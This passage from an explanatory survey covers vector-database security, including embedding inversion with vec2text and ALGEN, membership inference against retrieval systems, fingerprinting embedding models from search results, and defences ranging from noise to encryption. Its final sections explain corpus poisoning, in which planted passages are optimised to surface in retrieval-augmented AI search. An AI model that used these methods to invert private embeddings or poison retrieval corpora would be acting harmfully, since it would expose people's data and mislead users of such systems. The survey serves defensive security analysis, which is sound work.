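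- In Chroma, searches no longer returned the deleted records, but the files stayed the same size. The researchers extracted all 500 vectors, and each had a cosine similarity above 0.999 with the original.
- In FAISS, a library for searching vectors, all the vectors remained because the type of index they chose has no delete function. This is hardly a hidden leak, since an attempt to delete something produces an error message.
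- In Weaviate, the file format prevented the researchers from extracting any vectors. The files grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion, which fits with the vectors still being there but doesn't prove it.

Some systems physically remove deleted vectors later, in batches. To recover those vectors, a thief would have to copy the files before the clean-up or find a backup made before it.

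The researchers next tried to turn deleted vectors back into text, using the public version of vec2text, the attack that guesses a text and repeatedly corrects the guess. On 98 Wikipedia biographies of living people, it recovered 25.5 percent of people's names, 46.4 percent of places, 44.7 percent of nationalities and other affiliations, and 6.2 percent of organisations. It recovered little of the wording, with a Rouge-L score of 18.5 out of 100.

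Some of this may be guesswork. Biographies often mention a large country or a well-known city. Vec2text was also trained on Wikipedia, so its training data may have included text about some of these people. In another test, Chakraborttii and colleagues added so much random noise to Wikipedia vectors that nothing of the original remained, and vec2text still scored about 7 on Rouge-L. Without the noise it scored about 21, so the vectors did contribute a good deal.

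A better check on names comes from 1,000 patient records that the researchers invented. They added abbreviations and typing errors to many of the records, and recovered 65 percent of first names, 49.9 percent of surnames and 28 percent of diagnoses. They also ran vec2text on 200 random vectors. The output often included a name, but never the surname of anyone in the data. The attack recovered no birth dates or medical record numbers. It got the patient's gender right 73 percent of the time, but guessing would be right about half the time.

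The attack failed almost completely on real medical notes. Its Rouge-L score was below 1 on 100 notes from MIMIC-III, a collection of American intensive-care records full of clinicians' shorthand. The original vec2text study did much better on hospital notes, but it used very short extracts and trained its own models.

Retraining vec2text on medical text raised the score to 7.7, and a wider search for candidate texts raised it to 23.2. The higher score covers only "the retained records", which the paper doesn't define, and may rest on very few notes. The retraining data included notes from MIMIC-III, and an earlier training run had used 80 of them, which would leave about 20 for testing. The first result offers a hospital little reassurance, but the second is weak evidence that a thief could read its notes.

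Chakraborttii and colleagues' experiment doesn't support their further conclusion that the thief doesn't need to know which embedding model produced the vectors. They reconstructed texts from GTR vectors with a version of vec2text made for GTR, and used three other models only to measure how similar the reconstructions were to the originals. When they ran the attack on vectors from an OpenAI model, the Rouge-L score was just 2.

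The attack is quick if the thief has the right model. A single guess took 31 milliseconds per record and was almost as good as the result of 20 rounds of correction. At that speed, one graphics processor could process a million deleted records in under nine hours.

### Destroying an encryption key

Chakraborttii and colleagues propose a remedy called epoch key rotation. Each user has a separate encryption key. When a user asks for deletion, the system encrypts that user's vectors and destroys the key, leaving numbers that nobody can distinguish from random noise. It then creates a new key for anything the user adds later and signs a record of the event. Encrypting 500 vectors took 2.5 milliseconds, and vec2text recovered nothing from them. Better inversion methods wouldn't help a thief, because without the key the encrypted numbers contain no trace of the original meaning.

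The method can't protect copies made before deletion. A search needs the vectors in readable form, and the proposed system encrypts them only at deletion, so a backup from the previous week still contains the originals. On the live server, encrypting the vectors has much the same effect as overwriting them with random numbers.

The key must also be permanently erased, which raises the problem of soft deletion again. In SQLite, a small database that many programs use, the ordinary delete command can leave the key readable in unused parts of the file. The researchers recommend keeping keys in separate secure hardware. An intruder with full control of the server could also copy a key from memory before the system destroys it. The signed record proves that the operator logged a key change at a certain time, but copies of the key or the vectors could still exist elsewhere.

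Search is also slightly less accurate until the operator cleans up the encrypted vectors, which stay in the database's network of links. In the researchers' test, searches found 90.4 percent of the ten nearest vectors, compared with 100 percent under soft deletion.

### Predicting a trait without recovering the text

An attacker who wants only one fact about a person can use attribute inference, which means predicting a trait from a stolen vector without reconstructing the original data. The attacker collects vectors for which the trait is known and predicts the trait from those most similar to the stolen one.

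Chakraborttii and colleagues used the image-and-text model CLIP to embed 4,324 photographs of 158 people, then deleted 158 of the resulting vectors. For each deleted vector, a program used the labels of the five most similar remaining vectors to predict who was in the picture. It was right 99 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent for random guessing.

The program could identify only people for whom it already had labelled pictures. The result also has little to do with deletion, because the deleted vectors were identical to the originals and someone who stole live vectors could do the same thing. Success depends on how well the embedding model separates the groups. On chest X-rays, the predictions failed with two models made for medical images, which gave very similar vectors to pictures from different groups. The experiment used only image embeddings, so it provides little evidence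 about how well a thief could predict, for example, a person's religion from an embedded message.

### What search results reveal

An attacker who can't access the files can still send queries to find out whether a particular document is in the corpus, which is called membership inference. This can matter even if the attacker already has the document. For example, finding someone's referral letter in an addiction clinic's database suggests that the person is a patient there. If the search displays the passages it retrieves, the attacker can enter a sentence from the document and see whether it comes back.

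Recent attacks target systems that hide the passages and show only an answer written from them. The attack in *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) checks whether statements in the answer follow from the document. Similar wording alone can mislead. One answer in the paper had a cosine similarity of 0.72 with a document that didn't support it, because the two shared a topic. A statement can also follow from a document that uses different words, as "1g per day" follows from "500mg twice daily".

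The attacker may not need the document's exact wording either. *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot, 2026) describes attacks on systems that retrieve stored examples to guide a text-writing model. The attacks send the opening parts of a text as queries, and they often did better than three earlier attacks when the attacker had only a paraphrase.

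Search times could in principle also leak information. Chakraborttii and colleagues suggest that an attacker could tell whether a vector had really been deleted, because searches near it became 4.3 percent faster after true deletion. The difference was 1.5 millionths of a second on the researchers' own machine. Internet delays ordinarily vary by far more than that, so the method would be very hard to use over the internet.

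Search results can also reveal which embedding model a system uses. Raelijohn and colleagues, whose attack compares the target's results with those of candidate models, introduced the method in July 2026 as the embedding inference attack. They measure agreement with the Jaccard index,

J = |S_v ∩ S_c| / |S_v ∪ S_c|

where S_v is the set of documents the target returns and S_c is the set a candidate returns. This is the number of documents in both sets divided by the number in either. If each system returns three documents and two are the same, J is 2/4, or 0.5. The attacker rules out a candidate as soon as J falls below 1 for any query, and stops when one candidate is left.

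Raelijohn and colleagues tested 13 open models, using each in turn as the target. Their main corpus had about 7,400 web passages from MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection for testing search. A small language model wrote a question for each passage. When the search returned three passages, 1,249 of the 7,433 questions were each enough to rule out all the wrong models. With five passages, the number rose to 4,547, because longer lists are more likely to differ between models. An attacker choosing questions at random therefore usually needs only a few to identify the model.

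Queries written to tell the models apart worked even better. The researchers tried 11 strings of random letters, 11 instructions and 11 questions about the system itself, such as "Who is your developer or creator?", and all 33 separated the models. They then tried the same queries on AnythingLLM, an application in which a text-writing model answers from retrieved passages, with three embedding models to tell apart. The text-writing model generally refused to answer the random strings, but the application still showed the retrieved passages, and the attacker needed only those to identify the embedding model.

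The results with a reranker are harder to interpret. When the target used one and the candidates didn't, the number of successful questions rose from 1,249 to 1,860, which Raelijohn and colleagues treat as an improvement in the attack. But a reranker changes which passages the target returns, so the attacker's copy of the correct model may no longer match the target. The strict rule would then eliminate the correct model too.

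One possible defence is to return only passages above a minimum similarity score. With a minimum of 0.5, none of the 33 special queries could still tell all the models apart, but 194 questions still succeeded with a minimum of 0.6. The effect on retrieval depends on the model. At 0.6, a multilingual model called LaBSE found only 2 percent of the relevant passages, down from 54 percent. A larger model, e5-large-v2, lost none, because almost every passage it returned scored above 0.75. An attacker might still recognise e5-large-v2 because it keeps returning passages when other models return none.

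The experiments assume that the attacker has the whole corpus and that the correct model is among the candidates. They didn't cover commercial models or cases where the target splits its documents differently from the attacker. Even a successful attack reveals only the name of the model. Raelijohn and colleagues worry that someone could reconstruct the private questions that students type into a homework service, but the attacker would also have to steal the questions' vectors, which the search results don't contain.

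## Can stored embeddings be protected without spoiling search?

Encrypting the disk protects stored embeddings from someone who steals it and leaves search results unchanged. Protecting them from whoever runs the database is much harder, because the database has to work out which passages are close to a query, and an attacker can use the same distances to test guesses about the hidden text. Scrambling every distance would stop the attacker but also make search unusable.

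The right defence depends on who might attack. A thief might copy the disk or a backup. A curious host, such as a cloud company, might run the database as agreed but read what it holds. An outsider might only be able to send queries and see the results. Elaasar and Lopes point out that some organisations store only embeddings to hold less personal data, and so may be keeping recoverable text without knowing it.

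### Noise and rounding

The simplest defence adds a small random number to each entry of the vector:

e′ = e + λn

Here e is the original embedding, n is a list of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and λ sets the noise level. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* by embedding a collection of biomedical abstracts with GTR and attacking the vectors with vec2text. They scored search quality with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. They scored the reconstructed text with Rouge-1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the reconstruction shares more words with the original.

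| Noise level λ | Search quality (nDCG@10) | Text recovered (Rouge-1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.243 | 93.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.242 | 84.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.230 | 36.3 |
| 0.02 | 0.206 | 22.0 |

At a noise level of 0.01, search lost about 5 percent of its quality and the attack recovered far less text. Seputis and colleagues also got their best results at 0.01. Search quality was low even without noise because Feng and colleagues cut each abstract to 32 tokens to suit the attack. With whole abstracts, the search quality score was 0.59.

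The table probably overstates how well noise protects embeddings, because this version of vec2text was trained only on clean vectors. At λ = 0.01, the noise in a vector of 768 numbers has a length of about 0.28, compared with 1 for the vector itself. The true text is usually still the closest match, so search keeps working, but an attack that tolerates noise better can still find the text too. ALGEN, the attack that works from a small number of leaked pairs, is much more tolerant. Chen and colleagues found that noise of 0.01 lowered its Rouge-L score on OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 only from 38 to 36. Noise of 0.05 lowered the score to 21, but it also made the vectors much less useful for other tasks. When a program used them to judge how two sentences were logically related, its accuracy fell from 74.5 to 49.5 percent, compared with about 33 percent for guessing.

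Rounding works similarly and needs no tuning. When Seputis and colleagues stored each number in 8 bits, vec2text's BLEU score on a collection of arguments fell from 59 to 19, while search quality stayed at 0.281. On short Quora questions, BLEU fell only from 36 to 27. Again, the attack had not been retrained on the altered vectors.

### Differential privacy

Local differential privacy gives noise a formal guarantee that doesn't depend on the attack. "Local" means that the owner adds the noise to each record before anyone else sees it. A random procedure M satisfies the definition if, for any two texts x and x′ and any set S of possible outputs,

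Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

If an attacker considers two texts equally likely, seeing the noisy vector can shift the odds to at most 2.7 to 1 when ε = 1. When ε = 16, the limit is almost nine million to one, so the guarantee rules out very little.

Useful search seems to need a very large ε. *SHARD* (Kurilenko, 2026) tested a slightly relaxed form of the definition on document vectors. At ε = 1, search quality was at most 0.011, too low to be useful. Noisy vectors reached the search quality of the paper's own method only at ε = 32,768, where e^ε has more than 14,000 digits. At that setting, an attacker holding the original vectors could match at least 99.5 percent of the noisy ones to the right record.

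A weaker definition, metric differential privacy, lets the permitted odds grow with the distance between the two texts. Chen and colleagues tested two methods of this kind, and the added noise reduced ALGEN's score to about 11 to 13. ALGEN got the same score from random vectors, so the noise had stopped the attack, although they counted both methods as failed defences because ALGEN kept more than a quarter of its original score. At ε = 12, the noise stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy in classifying sentences. This is encouraging, but the test didn't measure search. Also, if a classifier can still use the vectors, an attacker with more than 1,000 leaked pairs might be able to as well.

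Noise can also hide the user's query rather than the documents. The system in *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination* (2026) makes up for the lost precision by fetching many more candidates than it needs. With 10,000 candidates and ε = 8, it kept 94 to 97 percent of normal search quality on two large collections and took 3.9 seconds per query over a 100-megabit connection.

An operator can add noise to the similarity scores, which makes it harder for an outsider to infer the database's contents from the results. *ScoreShield* (2026) reports that strong privacy settings made a question-answering system less accurate than it was with no retrieved documents.

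### Training a network to hide the text

Noise damages useful and private information alike. Liu, Yao and colleagues, in *Eguard*, instead train a network to remove what an attacker needs and keep what the task needs. The network turns each embedding e into a protected embedding ê. Training tries to reduce the mutual information between the text x and ê,

I(x; ê) = H(x) − H(x | ê)

where H(x) is the uncertainty about the text beforehand and H(x | ê) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the vector. If the vector reveals nothing, the two are equal and the mutual information is zero. Since it is hard to calculate this directly for text, Eguard uses z, a numerical summary of the text made by another network. The full training objective is

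loss = task loss + α I(z; ê) + β I(k; a)

The task loss is the error on search or any other task the vectors are used for. The last term compares keywords k with their opposites a, and reducing it keeps words such as "hot" and "cold" apart. The weights α and β set the balance between the terms.

On a question-search task with T5 embeddings, the defense cut the attack's token F1 from 98.2 to 3.6, while search accuracy fell only from 96.9 to 96.7 percent. With one of the differential-privacy methods that Liu and colleagues tested for comparison, the attack's F1 was 21.7 and search accuracy fell to 48.9 percent.

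*Mitigating Privacy Risks in LLM Embeddings from Embedding Inversion* (2024), a longer version of the paper, also tested attackers who had the protective network. One trained a new attack on protected vectors and scored about 6. Another trained a network to undo the protection and recovered less than 8 percent of tokens. Both tests used short film reviews.

These scores are so low that they are hard to interpret. ALGEN scored about 12 on random vectors just by writing ordinary sentences, though on a different measure and different texts. A score of 4 or 6 may therefore mean that the attacking model broke down, not that the vector held no information about the text. If search still works, the vector must hold some information, because picking the right question out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits. An attacker with the protective network could embed a list of likely questions and find the one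 closest to the stolen vector, but neither test tried this.

Eguard also passes every embedding through an extra 24-layer network. Protection and accuracy both fell when Liu and colleagues trained the network on one embedding model and used it on another, so an operator who changes models would need to retrain it.

### Secret rotation

A rotation hides the numbers in a vector without changing any distance. The operator picks a secret orthogonal matrix T, which is a matrix whose transpose undoes it (TᵀT = I), and multiplies every stored vector and every query by it. For any two vectors x and y,

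(Tx) · (Ty) = xᵀTᵀTy = xᵀy = x · y

so every similarity score is exactly the same as before. For example, take the rotation that turns (a, b, c) into (c, −a, −b). A query (0.6, 0.8, 0) becomes (0, −0.6, −0.8), and a passage (0.8, 0.6, 0) becomes (0, −0.8, −0.6). Their dot product was 0.96 and still is.

Anyone who has T can multiply the rotated vectors by Tᵀ to get the originals back. Chakraborttii and colleagues confirmed that reversing the rotation restored vec2text's usual accuracy. T is often stored on the same machine as the vectors because the server has to rotate each new query.

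Keeping T elsewhere doesn't help for long if the attacker knows some of the texts. The attacker can use a standard calculation to find the rotation that best fits known pairs of original and rotated vectors. Kurilenko tested a system that first halved the number of dimensions in each vector, and the attack needed about as many pairs as there were dimensions left (384 for a 768-dimensional vector). After that, comparing the vectors with a collection of overlapping texts identified the right paragraph 99.8 percent of the time. Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026), in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, likewise needed only a few hundred pairs for each of three embedding models. Even without pairs, an attacker might be able to use mini-vec2vec, which aligns two models' vector spaces by matching clusters, since a rotated copy of a known model's space should be easier to align than the spaces of two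 different models.

Other secret linear changes have the same weakness. ALGEN calculates a matrix W that maps the stolen vectors to the attacker's own space. If the operator multiplies the vectors by T, the attacker can calculate T⁻¹W instead of W. Chen and colleagues found that a secret linear transformation lowered ALGEN's score on text-embedding-ada-002 from 38 to 32, and shuffling the positions of the numbers in each vector lowered it to 34. Multiplying every vector by a secret number is even weaker because, as Feng and colleagues note, rescaling the vectors to length 1 removes it.

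Kurilenko proposes giving each group of similar documents a separate rotation, so that a known pair helps an attacker with only one group. This lowered vec2text's token F1 from 66.5 to 24.2 when the attacker didn't know the rotation. But the start of each vector has no secret rotation, because the method uses that part to find the right group. When that part was long, eight known pairs restored much of the attack's accuracy.

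### Shadow queries

In September 2026, Feng and colleagues proposed replacing each document's stored embedding with embeddings of ten "shadow queries", which are questions or phrases that someone might use to find the document. A text-writing model reads the document and writes the queries. The operator then embeds them, shuffles them and stores them with a table that links each one to its document. The method protects documents but not the user's real query, which still reaches the host as an ordinary vector.

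Search quality changed by between −0.075 and +0.038 across ten collections. Vec2text's reconstructions averaged a Rouge-1 score of 27 against the original documents, compared with 40 when the operator added noise of 0.01. A better-informed attacker collected the nearest shadow queries and had a language model piece the document together. This attack averaged 34 and reached 45 on one collection.

The scores are low mostly because the shadow queries differ from the documents. On the biomedical abstracts, the shadow queries scored 29 against the documents and vec2text's reconstructions scored 28, so the attack may well have recovered the shadow queries almost intact. One shadow query was about whether a certain protein reduces tumours in multiple myeloma. A similar question written from a patient's record could reveal the diagnosis even if it shared few words with the record. The method also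 needs ten vectors per document and a large language model to read the whole corpus.

### Encryption

Encryption at rest scrambles the files on the disk, and the database decrypts the vectors in memory to search them. Search results stay the same, and the slowdown is usually small. A thief who takes the disk without the key gets nothing useful, but the host or an intruder who takes over the running server can still read the vectors in memory.

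Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The user encrypts the query vector q and sends it to the server. The server multiplies each encrypted entry by the matching entry of a document vector d and adds up the products, which gives an encrypted q · d that only the user can decrypt. *GoldenRetriever* (2026) describes a system that encrypts the query but not the document vectors, so the host can't read the query but can still try to reconstruct the documents' text from their vectors. Encrypting both sides is possible, but Kurilenko thinks it takes too much computation for searching a million documents.

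Even with only the query encrypted, searching a large collection is slow. In *Billion-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search under Fully Homomorphic Encryption on a Single GPU*, Isozaki, Bratina and Kim (2026) searched a billion image vectors in about 6 seconds per query by shortening the vectors and scoring only a small set of candidates. The correct image was among the top ten 90 percent of the time. A faster version took 1.8 seconds and found it 78 percent of the time. These times exclude time spent on the network and on decryption on the user's computer.

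The host may also learn something from which records a search touches. Kurilenko's system encrypts the query and the scores, but the host still sees the candidates' identifiers. If the candidates are all documents about one illness, the host can guess the question. *MESS* (Cui and Dinh, 2026) describes a system designed to hide the documents, the queries and these access patterns together. It turns vectors into strings of bits, flips some at random and searches the altered strings, with up to 15 times less delay than earlier private systems. But the speed doesn't show how strong the privacy is. When *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination* applied random bit-flipping under a formal privacy guarantee, search kept only 5.7 percent of its quality.

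### Checking permissions before the search

Many databases hold documents that only some users may read. An operator usually assigns each user one or more roles, such as "nurse" or "accountant", and gives each role permission to read certain documents. The simplest way to enforce these permissions in vector search is to fetch a fixed number of the nearest passages and then remove the forbidden ones. If the search fetches five passages and all are forbidden, the user gets nothing, even if the sixth nearest is relevant and permitted.

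Filtering late also lets forbidden text into the system's working memory, where a later step may leak it. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which late filtering exposed unauthorised text in 86.1 percent of queries. It also cites two studies in which checking permissions inside the database engine eliminated leaks between customers. That check depends on accurate labels, since the search will return a confidential document that someone has marked as public.

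Checking access early either takes more storage or slows the search. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) explains that a separate index for each role needs no filtering, but a document shared by ten roles takes up ten times the space. With one shared index, the search spends much of its time on vectors the user can't see. The paper recommends separate sections for roles that can read little of the collection and a shared index for roles that can read most of it.

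Some designs build the permission into the vector. The system adds an extra block of numbers, called an anchor, with a different anchor for each access policy. If the anchors are at right angles to one another and have length M, a query and a document under the same policy score

(q · d + M²) / (1 + M²)

while the score under different policies is at most 1 / (1 + M²). Since q · d is never below −1, every permitted document ranks above every forbidden one if M² is greater than 2. Forbidden documents can still fill the bottom of the list if the user may read fewer than k documents. Nouyep and colleagues found that designs of this type separated users well in ordinary searches, but that the vectors could reveal which documents shared a policy. A user who got a few hundred pairs of vectors from the host could also recover original embeddings that the policy was meant to protect.

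### What a careful operator can do now

| Defence | Thief of the disk | Curious host | Outsider with queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise or rounding of vectors | Weakens some attacks | Weakens some attacks | Little effect |
| Eguard | Stopped the attacks tested | Stopped the attacks tested | Little effect |
| Secret rotation | Fails if the thief gets the key or enough known pairs | Fails if the host gets the key or enough known pairs | No effect |
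| Shadow queries | Hide wording, not subject | Hide wording, not subject | Little effect |
| Encryption at rest | Stops, if the key is elsewhere | No effect | No effect |
| Encrypted queries | No effect on stored documents | Hide the query, not the documents | No effect |
| Permission checks in the database | No effect | No effect | Stop access to forbidden documents |

An operator who trusts the host can get good protection with fairly little overhead by encrypting disks and backups, keeping the key on separate hardware, requiring a login, and checking permissions during the search. The main overhead is managing the keys and the extra storage or computing for the permission checks. The system should return passages without their vectors, so that outsiders don't receive vectors they could invert. Storing vectors as 8-bit numbers is worthwhile just to save disk space, but it may not stop an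 attacker who trains an inversion model on rounded vectors.

An operator who doesn't trust the host has worse options. Running the database in-house preserves search quality but requires hardware and staff. Encrypted queries can add seconds to each search and leave the documents readable. Noise, Eguard and shadow queries may make it harder for the host to learn private information, but none has been shown to give a strong guarantee at settings where search still works well. For medical notes or private messages, it is safest to assume that a host who can search the vectors can also read much of the text.

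## Can an outsider decide what a search returns?

An outsider who can add text to the corpus and has a copy of the embedding model can often decide what a search returns on a chosen topic. In one experiment, ten passages planted among 8.8 million reached the top ten results for more than half of the queries on a topic with six of the nine embedding models tested. Controlling the results for queries on all topics is much harder. Nearly all the evidence comes from researchers' own copies of search systems, so it gives little idea of how often anyone does this to a live system.

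### Planting text and planting vectors

Corpus poisoning can mean planting either text or vectors. In both cases the attacker leaves the embedding model and its training data alone.

Anyone who can publish on a site from which the system collects documents can plant text, for example by editing a Wikipedia page or writing a product description. The system embeds this text like any other, so the attacker can influence its vector only by choosing the words.

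Planting a vector gives an attacker direct control, because the attacker picks the numbers and can attach any text to them. To do this, the attacker needs either write access to the vector database or an operator who downloads a dataset the attacker has tampered with. Hugging Face, the public site for sharing models, also hosts document collections with ready-made embeddings, and an operator who loads one may trust the vectors without checking them.

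### Why one passage can match many queries

Suppose an attacker wants a single passage to score well for n queries whose embeddings q₁, …, qₙ all have length 1. If the passage's embedding p also has length 1, its average cosine similarity with the queries is

(1/n) Σ p · qᵢ = p · m, where m = (1/n) Σ qᵢ

Here m is the mean of the query embeddings. The product p · m is largest when p points in the same direction as m, so the best possible vector is m / ‖m‖, the mean rescaled to length 1. This calculation doesn't use the corpus, so the attacker can find the target vector without seeing any stored documents.

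To see how well this vector does, suppose that every pair of queries has the same cosine similarity r. Multiplying out ‖m‖² gives n terms equal to 1 and n(n − 1) terms equal to r, all divided by n²:

‖m‖² = (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The product of each query with m is this same number. Dividing it by ‖m‖ gives the planted vector's cosine similarity with each query:

cos = √[(1 + (n − 1)r) / n]

For 25 unrelated queries, with r = 0, the similarity is only 0.2, and genuine passages will usually score much higher. For 25 queries on one subject, with r = 0.7, the similarity is 0.84. Adding more queries of the same kind barely lowers it, since the formula approaches √0.7, or about 0.84. A thousand questions about one celebrity are therefore about as easy to capture as 25. An attacker who wants to cover varied queries can sort them into groups of similar ones and plant a passage for each group.

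A high average score doesn't guarantee a place in the top k results, because that also depends on how well the genuine passages score. If k is 10, a search won't return a planted passage that scores 0.84 when ten genuine ones score 0.9.

### From a vector to words

An attacker who plants text still has to find words whose embedding lies close to the mean. This is embedding inversion with a target the attacker chooses, and it is easier than recovering a stolen text in one respect, because the words don't have to make sense. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which wording changes should raise the score and make them one after another.

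Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, got planted passages returned for queries the attacker had never seen. They built the passages from one set of questions, tested them on another, and counted a success when at least one planted passage reached the top 20 results. On Contriever, an open retriever, one planted passage among 2.7 million succeeded for 84 percent of the questions in Natural Questions, a collection of questions answered from Wikipedia. On the other four single-vector models, one passage succeeded for at most 2.4 percent of questions, and 50 passages succeeded for 12 to 81 percent. With 500 passages, less than 0.02 percent of the corpus, the attack succeeded for at least half of the questions on each of these models.

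The planted passages also worked in collections they were not made for. When fifty passages built from Natural Questions were added to a financial collection, Contriever returned planted passages for 94 percent of questions. When each passage had to open with a fixed piece of misinformation, ten passages still succeeded for 60 percent of questions.

Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, reran the original code and got broadly the same results, with one large exception. For a version of Contriever with extra training, a single passage succeeded 48.4 percent of the time, while the original paper had reported 0.5 percent. They suspect a typo, but the original team did not reply to them. They also cut the time to make one passage from four hours to 15 minutes, with similar success, by targeting the mean of a batch of queries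 instead of handling each query separately.

The same team then tried the attack without any queries, aiming at the mean of the stored passages. On two small collections, planting passages equal to 0.01 percent of the corpus fooled both versions of Contriever on more than 80 percent of queries. That was about one passage in the first collection and six in the second. The attack hardly affected three of the seven models they tested.

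Contriever is vulnerable to planted passages because it ranks passages by dot product without first rescaling the vectors to length 1, so a very long vector can score well for queries that it only loosely matches. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas found that planted passages for Contriever had an average vector length of 8.5, compared with 1.7 for ordinary passages. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a longer vector gains no advantage. Researchers often choose Contriever for attack experiments, and the results exaggerate the danger to systems that use cosine similarity.

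### What the attacker knows about the queries

Ben-Tov and Sharif built a stronger attack, GASLITE, and ran it against nine embedding models, using the 8.8 million web passages in Microsoft's MS MARCO collection. Each planted passage began with a fixed message, such as a negative statement about a public figure, followed by 100 tokens chosen to bring the passage's vector close to the target. The researchers compared attackers with three levels of knowledge about what users would ask.

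| What the attacker knows | Passages planted | Planted passage in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| The exact query | 1 | Always, and always in first place |
| The topic, with a sample of queries | 10 | More than half of new queries, on six of nine models |
| Only a broad sample of all queries | 100 | 5 to 20 percent of new queries, on most models |

The single-query test used 50 queries. The message alone never reached the top ten, but simply padding the passage with the query got it there 31 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the model. An attacker targeting one known query may therefore need no special technique.

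For the topic test, Ben-Tov and Sharif chose eight topics, such as Harry Potter. They used half of the queries on each topic to build the passages and the other half to test them. Padding passages with sample queries mostly failed on this test. Ten GASLITE passages, about 0.0001 percent of the corpus, reached the top 100 for nearly every query on all nine models, though they sometimes missed the top ten.

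These results follow the pattern of the formula, which puts the ceiling much lower for unrelated queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif also checked the ceiling directly by planting the exact mean vectors instead of text. GASLITE's passages achieved most of the success that these vectors did. For the models tested, finding suitable words was therefore a minor obstacle, and the spread of the queries limited the attack more.

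Embedding models differ in how far apart they place texts. A model called E5 gives even unrelated texts similar vectors. The planted message alone had an average cosine similarity of 0.69 with the test queries in E5, compared with 0.02 in a model called MiniLM. E5 was consistently easier to attack, probably because its queries occupy a smaller region, so one passage can be close to more of them.

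### Retrievers built on large language models

Newer retrievers seem harder to poison, though how much harder is uncertain. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (April 2026) reports attacks on eight retrievers, six of them built on large language models, using the word-replacement method from 2023. With 50 planted passages, the share of new queries that returned at least one in the top 20 was:

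| Retriever | Lowest and highest of three collections, percent |
|---|---|
| Contriever (older type) | 89 to 99.5 |
| BGE-M3 (older type) | 6 to 55 |
| Linq | 0.7 to 44 |
| ReasonEmbed | 10 to 24 |
| DIVER | 8 to 21 |
| Qwen3 | 0.3 to 11 |
| ReasonIR | 0.1 to 4 |
| GTE | 0 |

The attack may work less well against larger models. On HotpotQA, a collection of questions that each draw on more than one Wikipedia article, it succeeded 25 percent of the time against the smallest Qwen3 model and 11 percent against the largest.

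GASLITE did better against the smallest Qwen3 model. Ben-Tov and Sharif reached the top ten every time when they knew the query. When they knew only the topic, the model was about as vulnerable as the nine older models were on average. The two studies' tasks differed, since the April study targeted varied questions, which are harder to capture. But it also used a weaker method of finding words, so GTE's score of zero may only mean that this method failed. Planting exact mean vectors would help settle this, because it requires no search for words.

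The spread of the vectors mattered here too. Among seven of the retrievers, those that gave unrelated texts more similar vectors were easier to poison on MS MARCO, with a correlation of 0.91. Seven models are too few to conclude much about the cause.

### Attacking without a copy of the model

All the attacks above assume that the attacker has the model's weights. This is realistic for the many systems that use open models, and search results alone can sometimes reveal which open model a system uses. If the attacker guesses the wrong model, the planted text is nearly useless. The April 2026 study tested passages made for each of its eight retrievers on the other seven, and every combination succeeded for less than 1 percent of queries.

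An attacker who can send queries can also train an imitation of the hidden model. In *SentAttack*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) assumed that the attacker sees only the ten documents returned for each query, in order. The attacker collects many of these lists, trains a substitute model to reproduce the rankings, and uses that model to revise a document so that the document resembles the genuine results for one chosen query.

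In a test of 300 queries over MS MARCO's web documents, the attack moved 55 percent of the documents originally ranked between 101st and 200th into the top ten, and 35 percent of those originally ranked below 1,000th. Hiding the model's weights gave this system little protection. In a separate comparison on a mixed set of documents, the imitation attack succeeded 35 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the same attack with full access to the model.

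The attack targeted an older BERT-type retriever and may not work as well against a large modern one, which is harder to imitate. It also works on only one query at a time and must first send many queries, which an operator could limit.

### Tests on working software

A real search system splits documents up and may hold thousands of competing passages, which could keep a planted text out of the results. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested this with OpenWebUI, a popular chat application that searches a user's documents. Using its default settings, they loaded the seven Harry Potter books and inserted ten passages they had made earlier for MS MARCO queries. The application returned a planted passage among its top three results for 65 percent of 20 new questions, compared with 5 percent when they inserted the bare message. It returned planted passages this often even though it had split some of them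 and joined them to ordinary text.

In a second test, they added advertisements for an invented phone brand to the MS MARCO corpus, along with 200 passages promoting real phones. Ten plain copies of the advertisement never reached the top ten results for questions from phone buyers. Ten optimised copies reached the top ten for 76 percent of the questions, about as often as the roughly 115,000 passages that mention the iPhone.

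*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) describes a "production case study" on 156,777 documents from a network-security company's public documentation. Attack documents made for other collections failed in all three scenarios, while those made with the right embedding model ranked first or second in all three. Three scenarios are very few, and Thornton doesn't report planting anything in the company's live search.

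These tests are fairly strong evidence that ordinary software doesn't stop planted text once it is in the index. They don't show how often an outsider can get text into a live index, or how long it would stay before a moderator removed it. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas call corpus poisoning "fairly common" in practice and give malicious product descriptions as an example, but they cite no incident. Their claim is weak evidence, and it doesn't distinguish attacks on embeddings from ordinary search spam.

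### Vectors near the centre

An attacker who can plant vectors directly doesn't need to find text that produces them, and may not need to know the queries either, because a few vectors tend to be nearest neighbours of very many others. This tendency is called hubness, and points near the centre of a large collection are especially likely to be hubs.

If the stored vectors are independent draws from one distribution, the average squared distance from a stored vector to the centre is about V, the sum of the variances of all the entries in a vector. The average squared distance between two stored vectors is 2V, because both vary. A stored vector is therefore typically √2, or about 1.4, times as far from another stored vector as from the centre. With a few dimensions, these distances vary so much that some stored vectors are still closer than the centre, but with hundreds of dimensions the variation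 is small compared with the average, and the centre can be closer than every other stored vector.

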